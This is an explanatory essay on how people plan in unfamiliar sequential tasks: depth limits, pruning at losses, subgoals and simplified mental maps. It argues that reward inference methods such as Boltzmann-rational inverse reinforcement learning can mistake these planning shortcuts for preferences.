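# How People Plan in Unfamiliar Sequential Tasks, and How Reward Inference Misreads Them

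## Planning problems, and inferring what someone wants from what they do

In a sequential task, each choice changes which choices and rewards come later. Examples include walking through a maze, playing a board game and driving across a city. Psychologists use such tasks to study how people plan. Computer scientists and economists use them for reward inference, which means estimating what someone wants from what they do. Reward inference depends on the study of planning, because it requires some account of how wants turn into behaviour. The usual account assumes that people plan over the whole task and make only random errors, which is a strong assumption about someone who has just entered an unfamiliar maze.

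### A maze as a Markov decision process

Both fields model sequential tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). A small maze illustrates the parts of an MDP. Someone stands at a fork. The left passage leads through one empty cell to a cup of coffee, two moves away. The right passage leads through two empty cells to a sandwich, three moves away. Every door locks behind the walker, and the walk ends when they reach either prize.

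The states are the cells the walker can occupy, and the actions are the moves available in each cell. Transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each next state after a given action. Every move works as intended here, but *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated a grid of ice on which a step goes the chosen way with probability 0.8 and otherwise slides off to one side. Rewards are numbers that represent what the walker cares about, say 5 for the coffee, 10 for the sandwich and 0 for an empty cell. The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later; at γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each move of delay. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

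"Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. If one door needed a key, the state would have to include both the walker's cell and whether they hold the key.

The quantity that matters most in what follows is the Q-value, the long-run value of an action. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted value of everything that comes after, on the assumption that the walker goes on to act as well as possible:

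Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. At the fork, going left earns nothing on the first move and 5 on the second, so Q(fork, left) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Going right earns 10 on the third move, so Q(fork, right) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The best policy is therefore to go right, even though the coffee is closer.

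Researchers often encourage speed through the rewards instead of the discount. In Sutton and Barto's maze example, the agent receives −1 for every time step before it escapes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, let a walker move from each cell in any of eight directions or stay put. Until it reached the goal, the walker received −1 for moving straight or standing still and −√2 for moving diagonally.

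### Why nobody thinks it all through

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. The standard picture is a decision tree, whose nodes are states and whose arrows are actions. The tree for the fork has two branches. Trees for real tasks quickly become unmanageable, because K options at each of N steps give K^N possible sequences.

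A maze with four moves at every step has 4¹⁰ possible ten-step sequences, a little over a million, and about 1.1 trillion twenty-step sequences. Some of the brain recordings that Kuperwajs and colleagues review suggest a slow, step-by-step mental simulation that takes around 800 milliseconds per state. At that pace, a person who simulated every move in the tree of ten-step sequences once would need about thirteen days, and the twenty-step tree would take some 37,000 years. The recordings also show a much faster replay, with as little as 40 milliseconds between steps, but even at that speed the twenty-step tree would take more than 1,800 years.

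In a small maze, a computer can get around this because many of those sequences pass through the same cells. A program can keep one value per cell and revise the values in repeated sweeps until they settle. One sweep takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, according to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For 100 cells and four moves, that is about 40,000 operations, which is trivial for a computer. The method stops being practical when there are too many states to list. Kuperwajs and colleagues estimate that the game 4-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe played on a 4 × 9 board, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ non-terminal positions.

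An inference algorithm can have the exact Q-values of a maze that the person in it has only glanced at. The person has to shrink the search tree somehow, most obviously by limiting their planning depth, the number of steps ahead they simulate.

### Habit, and what a new task takes away

People do not plan every choice. When commuting to work, for example, they repeat what has worked before, which takes almost no thought. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, call planning with a model of the task "model-based" and learning the value of actions directly from their past results "model-free".

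Psychologists use the two-step task to separate habit from planning. A participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to one particular pair of further options but occasionally to the other pair. The participant then chooses from that pair and may win money, with odds that drift over time. Suppose someone's first choice leads to the less likely pair, and they win there. A habit learner would repeat the first choice because it ended in a win, whereas a planner would switch because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the pair that just paid. People's behaviour turned out to be a mixture of the two. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that researchers still disagree about how to interpret this mixture. Some argue that a sophisticated habit learner can look like a planner, and others that a planner with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a habit learner.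 The second possibility is also a warning for reward inference, because it means that the same choices can come from quite different thinking.

A person who knows how a task works can plan a good action in a state they have never encountered. A model-free learner, which relies on habit, has no basis for choosing until actions in the same or similar states have been rewarded or gone unrewarded. People therefore have few habits to use in a novel task, meaning one whose layout, rules or dynamics they have not practised. They may have some, because old habits, such as heading straight for a visible goal, carry over where the new task resembles a familiar one.

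Different kinds of novelty change different parts of the MDP. A new layout changes which cells connect and where the prizes are, but walking works as before. New rules change which actions are legal or what counts as winning, as when someone who knows tic-tac-toe first plays 4-in-a-row. New dynamics change what an action does, for example if the floor of the maze turns out to be ice. A person who can see the whole layout on a screen has an accurate model of the task and lacks only the time to search it. When the dynamics are hidden, their model is partly a guess, and even flawless planning with a wrong guess will produce odd moves.

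### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main form of reward inference. It infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward. The first algorithms, which Ng and Russell published in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even under this generous assumption, the answer is not unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and many less trivial rewards fit the same path through a maze.

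Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the output should be a probability distribution over rewards. They obtained it from Bayes' rule. For a candidate reward R and a record D of states and actions,

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The prior P(R) is how plausible the reward is before any behaviour is observed. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that a person with that reward would have acted as recorded, so specifying it requires a theory of human choice. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person tries to maximise total reward and that their policy does not change with experience. The second assumption lets the algorithm treat each step as independent evidence and multiply the probabilities.

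For the probability of a single step they used what is now called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q is the long-run value of the action under the candidate reward R, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. Beta, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly choice depends on value. At the fork the two Q-values differ by 3.6. With β = 0 the walker picks at random and turns right half the time. They turn right 59% of the time with β = 0.1, 86% with β = 0.5, and 97% with β = 1. For any positive beta, mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows. As Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, beta has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving beta leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

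Now suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the walker values the sandwich at 10 and the coffee at 5, or the other way round. The walker turns right. With β = 0.5, a sandwich lover does this with probability 0.86 and a coffee lover with probability 0.08, so the observer's belief that the walker prefers the sandwich rises from 50% to 92%. A second right turn on another day raises it to 99%.

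Some published versions, like Ramachandran and Amir's, compute Q as if the person will act perfectly after the current step. Others, including the one in Chan and colleagues' simulations, assume the same noise in later steps too. In both, Q covers the whole remaining task.

### Why the Boltzmann model became standard

One reason to use the Boltzmann model is that people make mistakes. If the observer at the fork assumed perfect choice, a record of three right turns and one left turn would be impossible under either candidate, so the observer could not choose between them. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5, the same record favours the sandwich by about 200 to 1. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used a closely related probabilistic model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because they wanted to learn from real driving data, which are noisy and imperfect.

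The formula is also easy to compute with. Economists had derived it decades earlier, and Rawat and Rust retrace the derivation. It assumes that a person adds a random shock, which the observer cannot see, to the value of each action and always picks the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices the observer sees have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Normally distributed shocks give no such closed formula and need far more computation.

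An argument from principle also supports the formula. It goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, and Pitis extends it to sequential tasks. The argument requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference in their values, and not on what other actions are available. With three or more actions, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so the function that turns differences into odds must turn sums into products. If better actions are also always more likely, the function must be exponential. Pitis offers this as a standard for designing artificial agents, not as a finding about people, and the requirement is doubtful when options are near-duplicates. If the fork had a second, identical left passage, the formula would raise the chance of ending up with coffee from 14% to 25%, even though the walker and the prizes were the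 same.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the model empirically effective, citing Baker and colleagues among others. But in Baker and colleagues' experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where the figures were heading. The close fit between the model and these judgments is good evidence that observers expect others to be roughly rational, but much weaker evidence that people actually choose that way.

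Despite this, use of the model has continued to spread. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same likelihood. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google researchers estimated route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The Boltzmann model also underlies the training of chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that using a fixed beta there treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise and ignores systematic bias.

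Bayes' rule does not require this particular likelihood. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, any other model of the person can replace it without changing the rest of the method. The default matters most where the person is least practised, and some methods put people there on purpose. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) considers a maze with three goal squares and patches of lava. A demonstrator who always walks to the nearest goal will never reveal the other two. So in each round the algorithm chooses a new maze, the one in which it predicts its current estimate of the rewards will perform worst. In the paper's illustration, three mazes were enough to locate all the goals and most of the lava. The method models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational in every maze, including on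 the first attempt.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their algorithm on two simulated agents that were already close to optimal. One had nearly finished learning its task, and the other planned only slightly short of the full horizon. Someone new to a maze may be far from optimal. They are still learning, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration. They may also see the coffee but not look far enough ahead to notice the sandwich. What does reward inference produce when the demonstrations come from people in mazes and games they have never seen before?

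## Looking only a few steps ahead

A depth-h planner cuts the search tree off after h steps. It adds up the rewards it expects over those steps, makes some estimate of everything after that, takes the action with the highest total, and then plans afresh from wherever it lands. Its Q-value has a step counter:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₋₁(s′)

Each simulated step lowers the counter by one. While the counter is above zero, V is the value of the best action in s′ by the same formula. When the counter reaches zero, the planner stops simulating and uses V₀(s′), its estimate of what the state s′ is worth. If every move works as intended, the total for a path is

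r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰV₀(sₕ)

where r₀ is the reward for the very next move and sₕ is the state after h moves. A myopic planner has h = 1.

Suppose a maze begins with a junction. The left arm has a reward of 2 that takes two steps to reach, and the right arm has a reward of 10 that takes six. A door locks behind the visitor, so they can have only one. If we ignore discounting for now, someone who plans over the whole maze goes right for the larger reward. A depth-3 planner that assigns zero value to anything beyond the three steps it simulates goes left, because it values the right arm at 0.

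This visitor is a bounded planner, an agent that pursues its real goals with a limited amount of planning. They prefer the reward of 10 to the reward of 2, and they reason correctly about the first three steps. If both rewards lay within three steps of the junction, they would behave perfectly. Their planning limit affects their behaviour only when something important lies beyond those three steps.

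### What lies beyond the horizon

The estimate V₀ can matter as much as the depth. Zero is the crudest choice, and a rule of thumb might do better. Suppose the visitor can see the right-hand prize on a map and guesses that any cell on the way to it is worth half as much as the prize. The same three steps of simulation now give 5 for the right arm and 2 for the left, so the visitor goes right.

A third possibility is to use habit. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people simulate as many steps as they can afford and then rely on values they have learned from experience. They call this "plan-until-habit". The habit value of an action is a running estimate, which each new experience moves towards what actually followed:

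Q_habit(s, a) ← Q_habit(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q_habit(s′, a′) − Q_habit(s, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience counts. In the plan-until-habit model, V₀ is the highest habit value available in the state where simulation stops. The person acts purely on habit at depth zero, relies more on planning as depth increases, and plans fully once the depth is large enough.

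The ordinary two-step task is too short to show anything in between, so Keramati and colleagues added a stage. Thirty students in London chose between two abstract images. Each image led to a particular pair of further images 70% of the time and to another pair otherwise. The student then chose an image from that pair, which led to one of two final states, again with 70/30 odds. There were four final states in total. Only one held a point at any time, and the point moved elsewhere after about five rounds.

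Two kinds of winning round separate the strategies. In the first, a student's first choice leads to the usual pair, but the second choice leads to an unusual final state, where the student wins the point. A habit learner repeats the first choice, as in the two-step task. A plan-until-habit student who simulates one step also repeats it, because it usually leads to the pair whose habit value has just risen. A full planner switches, because the other pair is the better route to that final state. In the second kind of round, the first step is unusual and the second is normal. The habit learner still repeats the first choice, but the other two switch.

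Half the students had two seconds for each choice and half had 700 milliseconds. In both groups, the model that best described the first choice mixed full planning with one-step planning that used habit values, and included no pure habit. The one-step strategy had significantly more weight in the hurried group. A simpler comparison of how often students repeated their choices only partly agreed. Under time pressure, signs of full planning were weaker after both wins and losses, but signs of one-step planning were stronger only after wins. With 15 students in each group, this difference between wins and losses may just reflect a lack of data. The experiment is still useful for thinking about reward inference because Keramati and colleagues assigned students to the groups at random and paid both groups for points, so a difference in what the students wanted is unlikely to explain the difference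 in their choices.

The first stage of the task never gives a reward, so someone who simulated one step and assigned zero to the rest would value both images at zero and choose between them at random. The students did not choose at random, which also rules out this crudest estimate. But they had 60 practice rounds and then hundreds of test rounds to build up habit values, which a newcomer to a maze lacks. If all habit values start at zero, plan-until-habit initially assigns zero to every step it has not simulated. The model may therefore describe the hundredth visit to the junction maze better than the first. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* extends the model and predicts that people search less deeply as their habit values become accurate.

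### Short horizons, discounting and noise

Two other kinds of visitor can turn left at the junction. One plans over the whole maze but discounts heavily, with a factor of 0.6 per step. The other also plans over the whole maze and does not discount, but chooses noisily, following the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1. A single left turn cannot tell an observer which kind of visitor made it. Changing the maze can:

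| Visitor | Original maze | Far reward raised from 10 to 1,000 | Both rewards two steps farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 3, zero beyond | Left | Left | No preference |
| Discount factor 0.6 | Left (0.72 against 0.47) | Right (0.72 against 46.7) | Left (0.26 against 0.17) |
| Noisy, β = 0.1 | Left 31% of the time | Almost never left | Left 31% of the time |

The discounted values here count the first step as a delay, so a reward on the sixth step is multiplied by 0.6⁶. Starting the discount one step later would raise both values in each pair by the same proportion, so the choices would stay the same.

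The discounter switches to the right arm once the far reward exceeds about 15.4. The depth-3 planner never switches, however large the reward, because they don't consider the sixth step. Repeated visits distinguish the noisy chooser, who would turn left on five visits in a row only about once in 350 attempts, while the depth-3 planner would do it every time. Real people are presumably noisy as well as short-sighted, so the contrast will be less sharp in practice.

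The difference between discounting and a short horizon matters to someone who wants to help the visitor. The discounter prefers a small reward soon, so going left gives them what they want, whereas the depth-3 planner goes left by mistake and would probably correct it if someone pointed out the other reward. Psychologists call a tendency to neglect long-term consequences "present bias". Felso, Jain and Lieder suggest in *Measuring the costs of planning* that this tendency, which is easy to take for impatience, might reflect the growing effort of looking further ahead.

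Some methods of reward inference nevertheless use the discount factor to stand in for planning depth. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that the two are not interchangeable. Let wₖ be the weight a planner gives to a reward k steps ahead. For a depth-h planner, w₀ is positive and wₖ is zero for every k from h onwards. An exponential discounter has weights c·γᵏ, with c positive and γ between 0 and 1. These shrink towards zero but never reach it, so the two sets of weights differ at every step from h onwards, whatever the values of c and γ.

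The proof shows that the weights differ, but different weights can still produce the same choice. In the original junction maze, both sets lead to a left turn. Telling them apart takes a combination of choices. Suppose the visitor who turned left also passes up a reward of 1 on the first step of another maze to get a reward of 2 on the third. An undiscounted depth-3 planner does both, but no single discount factor produces both choices. Waiting for the 2 requires γ² to be greater than ½, so the discount factor γ must be above about 0.71. But then 10 × γ⁴ is greater than 2.5, so in the junction maze the reward of 10 is worth more than the reward of 2 four steps earlier, and the discounter would turn right.

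The proposition also covers only the rewards that a planner adds up explicitly, not its estimate of what comes afterwards. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate is exact, their planners assign actions the same values at every depth. A visitor who knew that the right arm was worth 10 would not need to simulate it. Planning depth therefore affects behaviour only when people estimate poorly what lies beyond it, which is most likely in a novel task.

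### Measuring how far people look

Researchers can't observe planning directly, so they mostly fit models that plan different numbers of steps ahead to people's choices and see which fits best. Simpler evidence also points to limited depth. *Approximate planning in spatial search* reports that in the Tower of London puzzle, where people rearrange a stack in as few moves as possible, they fall further short of the best solution when the puzzle requires deeper planning. Careless mistakes could also contribute to this pattern, because longer puzzles give people more chances to make them.

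*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015) provides a more exact measurement. Participants chose a path up a triangular grid of disks, twelve rows high, that scrolled down a touchscreen with up to seven rows in view. They started at the single disk at the bottom and touched one disk in each row, choosing between the two directly above the last one. Bigger disks earned more, from 1 to 81 points. A greedy choice of a 64-point disk could therefore put an 81-point disk in the next row out of reach.

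Snider and colleagues described each strategy by how many rows ahead a person looks and how many rows they climb before planning again. They simulated planners with every combination and looked for those that scored as well as the human participants. When the grid scrolled slowly, the participants' scores matched those of a planner that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every row, and those of one that looked five rows ahead but followed each plan for several rows. When the grid scrolled three times as fast, the matching depths fell to two and three rows.

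One would expect this trade-off from people who check every path up to their horizon on a fixed budget of mental effort. There are 2ᵈ paths through the next d rows, and comparing them all takes about (d + 1) × 2ᵈ additions. Looking two rows ahead and replanning at every row takes 12 additions per step, which was also the budget that best matched the fast condition. The slow condition matched a budget of about 48. A more efficient method that reuses earlier sums fitted the participants less well. Participants reduced how far ahead they looked before they reduced the precision of their calculations, and they did not seem to save effort by chasing only the biggest disks or by avoiding the smallest.

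This may not apply to newcomers, because all six participants had practised for a full session on an earlier day, and two of them co-wrote the paper. The disks also showed every reward, so nobody had to remember or guess what lay ahead. Snider and colleagues suggest that the visual system may have helped by processing several places on the screen at once.

*Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) records part of people's planning as clicks and uses it to compare individuals. Participants steer a spider from the centre of a web to its edge, winning or losing game money at three points along the way. The amounts are hidden at first, but participants can pay one game dollar to reveal any of them with a click before the spider moves. The points nearest the start carry gains or losses of 2 or 4 dollars, and those at the edge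 24 or 48, so it makes sense to look at the edge first. A person who clicks only near the start is planning short-sightedly.

Felso's model assumes that people click when the expected improvement in their route outweighs the fee plus any personal penalty for depth. The penalty is a weight multiplied by one for the nearest points, two for the middle ones and three for those at the edge. Someone with a high weight finds it hard to think far ahead. Felso estimated the weights with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This method usually infers rewards from behaviour, but here the money at stake is known, so Felso used it to infer how hard each person finds it to think.

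The model that best fit the clicks of 122 people as a group had five kinds of cost, including depth. No single model fit most individuals best. The largest group, about 19% of participants, was best fit by a model whose only cost was the distance the mouse had to travel. Points at the edge of the web are both deeper in the plan and farther away on the screen, so some apparent short-sightedness may have come from reluctance to move the mouse. In a later experiment, Felso imposed different depth costs on participants, and the method reliably detected them for around 70% of people. The estimated costs did not predict how people described their own planning in questionnaires, so it is unclear how much the estimates reveal about planning outside the task.

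### Why choices alone leave depth uncertain

At most decision points, looking further ahead does not change the best move. In the junction maze, planners with depths 2, 3, 4 and 5 all turn left if they assign zero value to everything beyond their depth, so a left turn cannot distinguish between them. The same problem arose in the touchscreen task. Snider and colleagues used a computer search to design grids on which different strategies would produce different paths, but this only halved the overlap. Each participant faced up to 4,400 choices in the test session, and just 326 to 382 of them matched exactly one depth.

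The estimates also depend on the method. On the choices that matched exactly one depth, participants looked an average of 3.3 rows ahead in the slow condition and 2.8 in the fast one. Comparing scores had given four and two for people who replanned at every row. Both methods show that people look less far ahead when they have less time, but the size of the drop differs. Snider and colleagues also tested a broader path-matching method on simulated planners whose depth they knew, and it recovered only about half the true average. The score method was accurate to about a tenth of a row in the same kind of test, but it reduces a whole climb to one number and cannot separate depth from how often a person replans.

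A better statistical fit is not always decisive either. Felso tried adding a discount rate and risk aversion to the model of the spider task. The enlarged model fitted the clicks better by the usual statistical criterion, but the participants it simulated did not behave like the real ones.

Clicks and the timing of moves can help show how a person planned. Clicks reveal what the person looked at. On the touchscreen, participants' pauses became shorter near the top of the grid, starting at roughly the row where their estimated horizon reached the end and there was less left to work out. An algorithm that has only a record of moves lacks these clues. It may also lack the rewards, which all these experimenters set themselves, so they could concentrate on how people planned. If the rewards are unknown too, a left turn at the junction could come from a short-sighted visitor who prefers the right-hand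 prize or a far-sighted visitor who prefers the left-hand one.

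## Dropping branches, setting subgoals and simplifying the problem

The short-sighted visitor in the junction maze looks only three steps ahead on every path. People can also save effort more selectively, by looking far down one path and only a little way down another. They may stop considering a path once it turns unpleasant, break a journey into shorter ones, or plan with a simplified picture of the maze. These shortcuts lead to different mistakes, and any of these mistakes can look like a preference to someone who sees only the moves.

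### Stopping at a large loss

Pruning means dropping a branch of the decision tree before fully exploring it. A computer can prune safely if it can prove that a branch is worse than one it has already evaluated, but people rarely have enough information to prove this. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people follow a cruder rule and stop thinking about a path as soon as they reach a large loss.

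Forty-six volunteers in London moved between six boxes on a screen. In each box, they chose between two buttons, each leading to a different box, and every move won or lost money. The biggest win was 140 pence, and the small wins and losses were 20 pence. A few moves carried a large loss, which was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for a third. In each round, participants started in a random box with a set number of moves, from two to eight, and tried to make as much money as possible.

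Suppose a participant is in box 3 with three moves left. One route loses 20 pence, wins 20 and loses 20 again, totalling −20. Another starts with the large loss, loses a further 20 and then wins 140. For the group with the 140-pence loss, this route also totals −20, so they give up nothing by ignoring it. It earns +20 for the 100-pence group and +50 for the 70-pence group, so ignoring it costs them 40 and 70 pence respectively.

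The 140-pence group reliably avoided the large loss. The 70-pence group were willing to take it when they faced this three-move problem on its own, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the big win that followed it.

Huys and colleagues modelled this by supposing that a person may stop searching after any simulated move, and then counts everything beyond that point as zero:

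Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − p) · max Q(s′, a′)

The stopping probability p takes one value just after a large loss and another after all other moves, and in people who prune at losses the first value is higher. Multiplying by 1 − p works like a discount factor, so in this model someone who stops searching at random points is indistinguishable from someone who discounts the future. A person who prunes at losses behaves as if they discounted the future more steeply just after a large loss.

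The equation also explains why people who prune equally often can behave differently. If we assume for simplicity that they stop only after large losses, the costly route from box 3 is worth −70 + (1 − p) × 120 to the 70-pence group. This is better than the alternative's −20 as long as p is below about 58%. The limit is 33% for the 100-pence group, and for the 140-pence group any pruning at all makes the alternative look better. Someone who stops after half of all large losses would therefore take the costly route in the 70-pence group and avoid it in the other two.

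For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. A model that searched the whole tree predicted 77% of choices, and the best model predicted 91%. Pruning accounts for only part of that improvement, because the best model also included a general tendency to stop early and an attraction to boxes that had often led to money. This attraction led participants to move mistakenly from box 6 to box 1 about 40% of the time when they had only one move left. That move loses 20 pence but gives access to a 140-pence win on the following move, which they could no longer reach. The other button would have earned them 20 pence.

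A simpler explanation for the avoided routes would be loss aversion, where a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Suppose a route loses 20, loses 100 and then wins 140, for a total of +20. Someone who stops looking ahead at the large loss values the route at −120. Someone who adds up the whole route would reach the same figure only if they felt the loss of 100 as a loss of 240. Participants did weigh the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but adding pruning still improved the model after Huys and colleagues had allowed for this. The distinction matters for reward inference because strong feelings about losses are arguably part of what a person wants, whereas failing to look past a loss is not.

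Huys and colleagues call the pruning "Pavlovian", meaning that large losses trigger it as a reflex, whether or not it helps. Their main evidence is that the three groups pruned about equally, although pruning hurt performance in only two of them. But with about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that results from this task can also be reproduced by a version of the plan-until-habit model that extends a branch only when the extra information seems worth the effort. Some of the pruning may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about where further thought would help.

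People drop branches that are unlikely as well as those that involve large losses. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* describes a three-step game in which players steered a spaceship between planets, choosing at each step between a certain move and a risky one. The risky move had one likely outcome and two less likely ones. Players tended to leave the unlikely outcomes out of their planning, and also looked less far ahead. Someone who plans this way can end up in a rare disaster without having any preference for risk.

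In the London experiment, Huys and colleagues had participants practise before the rewards appeared, until they could reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts. The analysis also left out the first 24 rounds with money. The experiment therefore shows that people still prune after practice, but not how much they prune on a first attempt.

### Fragments and remembered routes

In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), a follow-up with a similar layout, Huys, Lally and colleagues found that people also divide long plans into fragments. Five moves with two options each make 32 possible sequences. Someone who first plans three moves to a subgoal and then plans the last two compares 8 sequences and then 4. Participants mostly ended their fragments with the 140-pence win, which saved nearly as much computation as any division could. Within the fragments they were less careful,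 combining partial searches with greedy single steps and still pruning at large losses.

Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, describe a participant who starts in box 5 with five moves. The best route collects the big win twice and incurs a 70-pence loss three times, for a total of 70 pence. Participants most often chose the second-best route, which earns 60. This route takes longer to reach the big win but has earned more money by that point, so it looks better to someone who plans only as far as the next win. It also looks better to someone who prunes at large losses, because the best route begins with one. Because this choice fits both explanations, Huys and colleagues had to model behaviour across many starting points and lengths to find evidence for each.

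People also stored fragments of plans and reused them instead of working them out again, which computer scientists call memoization. Participants came to favour different fragments depending on their early experience with the task. Daniel and colleagues give the example of someone in central London who wants to see a film in Notting Hill. If they work near Tottenham Court Road, they may start with the familiar trip there, while someone who is often at Victoria may prefer the Circle Line. Someone visiting a city for the first time would have no such fragments to reuse.

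The 140-pence win gave participants an obvious place to divide their plans. Daniel and colleagues ask how people would choose subgoals in a task without one, since finding the best division can be harder than the original task.

### Subgoals that make searching cheaper

*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the work of planning without making the route much worse. In the paper's example, someone leaves work for a post office they seldom visit. They know the way to a café, and the post office is easy to find from there, so they plan the trip in two parts.

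A subgoal saves work because the area to search grows faster than the distance. Suppose the post office is ten steps away on an open grid, and the planner checks the nearest cells first. There are 221 cells within ten steps of the start. With a subgoal halfway, the planner makes two five-step searches of 61 cells each, or 122 in total. In one of Correa and colleagues' simulations, a subgoal cut this kind of search from 49 cells to 26. It cut a better-informed search, which used a rough estimate of the distance to the goal to decide where to look next, from 28 cells to 13.

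The value of being at location s, on the way to a particular goal, is

V(s) = max [ −steps(s, z) − search cost(s, z) + V(z) ]

The maximum runs over the available subgoals z. The goal itself is always among them and has a value of zero, so the person can also plan the whole trip at once. The best set of subgoals has the highest average value over all the trips someone might make in that environment. A downtown station, which is on the way to many places, is therefore a better subgoal than a friend's house across town, which is useful only for visiting that friend.

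This planner will take a detour if it saves enough thinking. Suppose the café is six steps from work and six from the post office, which makes the trip through it two steps longer. The two searches now cover 85 cells each, for a total of 170, 51 fewer than the direct search. If checking a cell takes as much effort as taking a step, the saved checks far outweigh the two extra steps. An observer who ignores the effort of thinking would see someone go out of their way to pass a café and might reasonably conclude that they like coffee.

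*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with 806 people. Each participant learned one of 30 networks, each with eight locations. The locations appeared as icons placed randomly around a circle, so distance on the screen gave no clue to the route. Participants could study the full network between trips, but while moving they saw only the connections from their current location. After 30 multi-step trips, mixed with some one-step trips, they answered questions such as which location they would visit on the way from A to B.

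The proposed model predicted these answers better than two other theories of how people should divide up a task. A simple measure called betweenness centrality, which counts how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations, predicted them even better. People might be able to estimate it roughly by remembering which places they keep passing through, and so find good subgoals without comparing every possible set. A newcomer lacks that experience and would have to guess or use a visible landmark.

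The evidence that people navigated by these subgoals is weaker. For trips with several equally short routes, Correa and colleagues checked whether participants had taken one that passed through the subgoal they later named. Participants had done so 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen randomly among the shortest routes. People who named subgoals more often also took somewhat shorter paths, but this may be because better navigators are more aware of useful places along the way. The analysis also excluded people who were still taking routes at least 75% longer than necessary in the second half of their practice, and they may be the most like someone new to a maze.

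The theory also has trouble explaining an older result. In a 2014 experiment by Solway and colleagues, people chose where to put a bus stop in a network, and overwhelmingly picked the bottlenecks between its two halves. In the 2020 version of the model, no subgoal in that network reduced the computation needed for planning. Correa and colleagues suggest that choosing a bus stop may involve a different kind of thinking from planning a trip. The model did match another experiment from the 2014 paper, in which people recognised more quickly that a location was on their route if it was a bottleneck.

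### Leaving things off the map

Pruning and subgoals change how a person searches the maze. A person can also simplify the maze itself before searching it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified version a construal. It contains some of the task's causes and effects, such as "walking into this obstacle stops me", and leaves out the others. Their theory, value-guided construal, scores each possible construal c by its value of representation:

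VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified task, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real task, and C(c) is the effort of keeping the details in mind, which Ho and colleagues measure by the number of details in c.

Suppose crossing a living room is worth 20 points to someone. A couch stands in the way and a lamp stands in a corner. If they leave both objects out of their construal, they stumble over the couch and lose 5 points, for a score of 15. If they include only the couch, they lose 1 point by walking around it and 1 more by keeping it in mind, for a score of 18. Including the lamp as well lowers the score to 17, because keeping it in mind loses another point and doesn't change the route. The best construal therefore contains only the couch. If stumbling lost them only 1.5 points, however, the best construal would be empty, with a score of 18.5. The person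 would then stumble over a couch in plain view, because planning around it would lose them 2 points.

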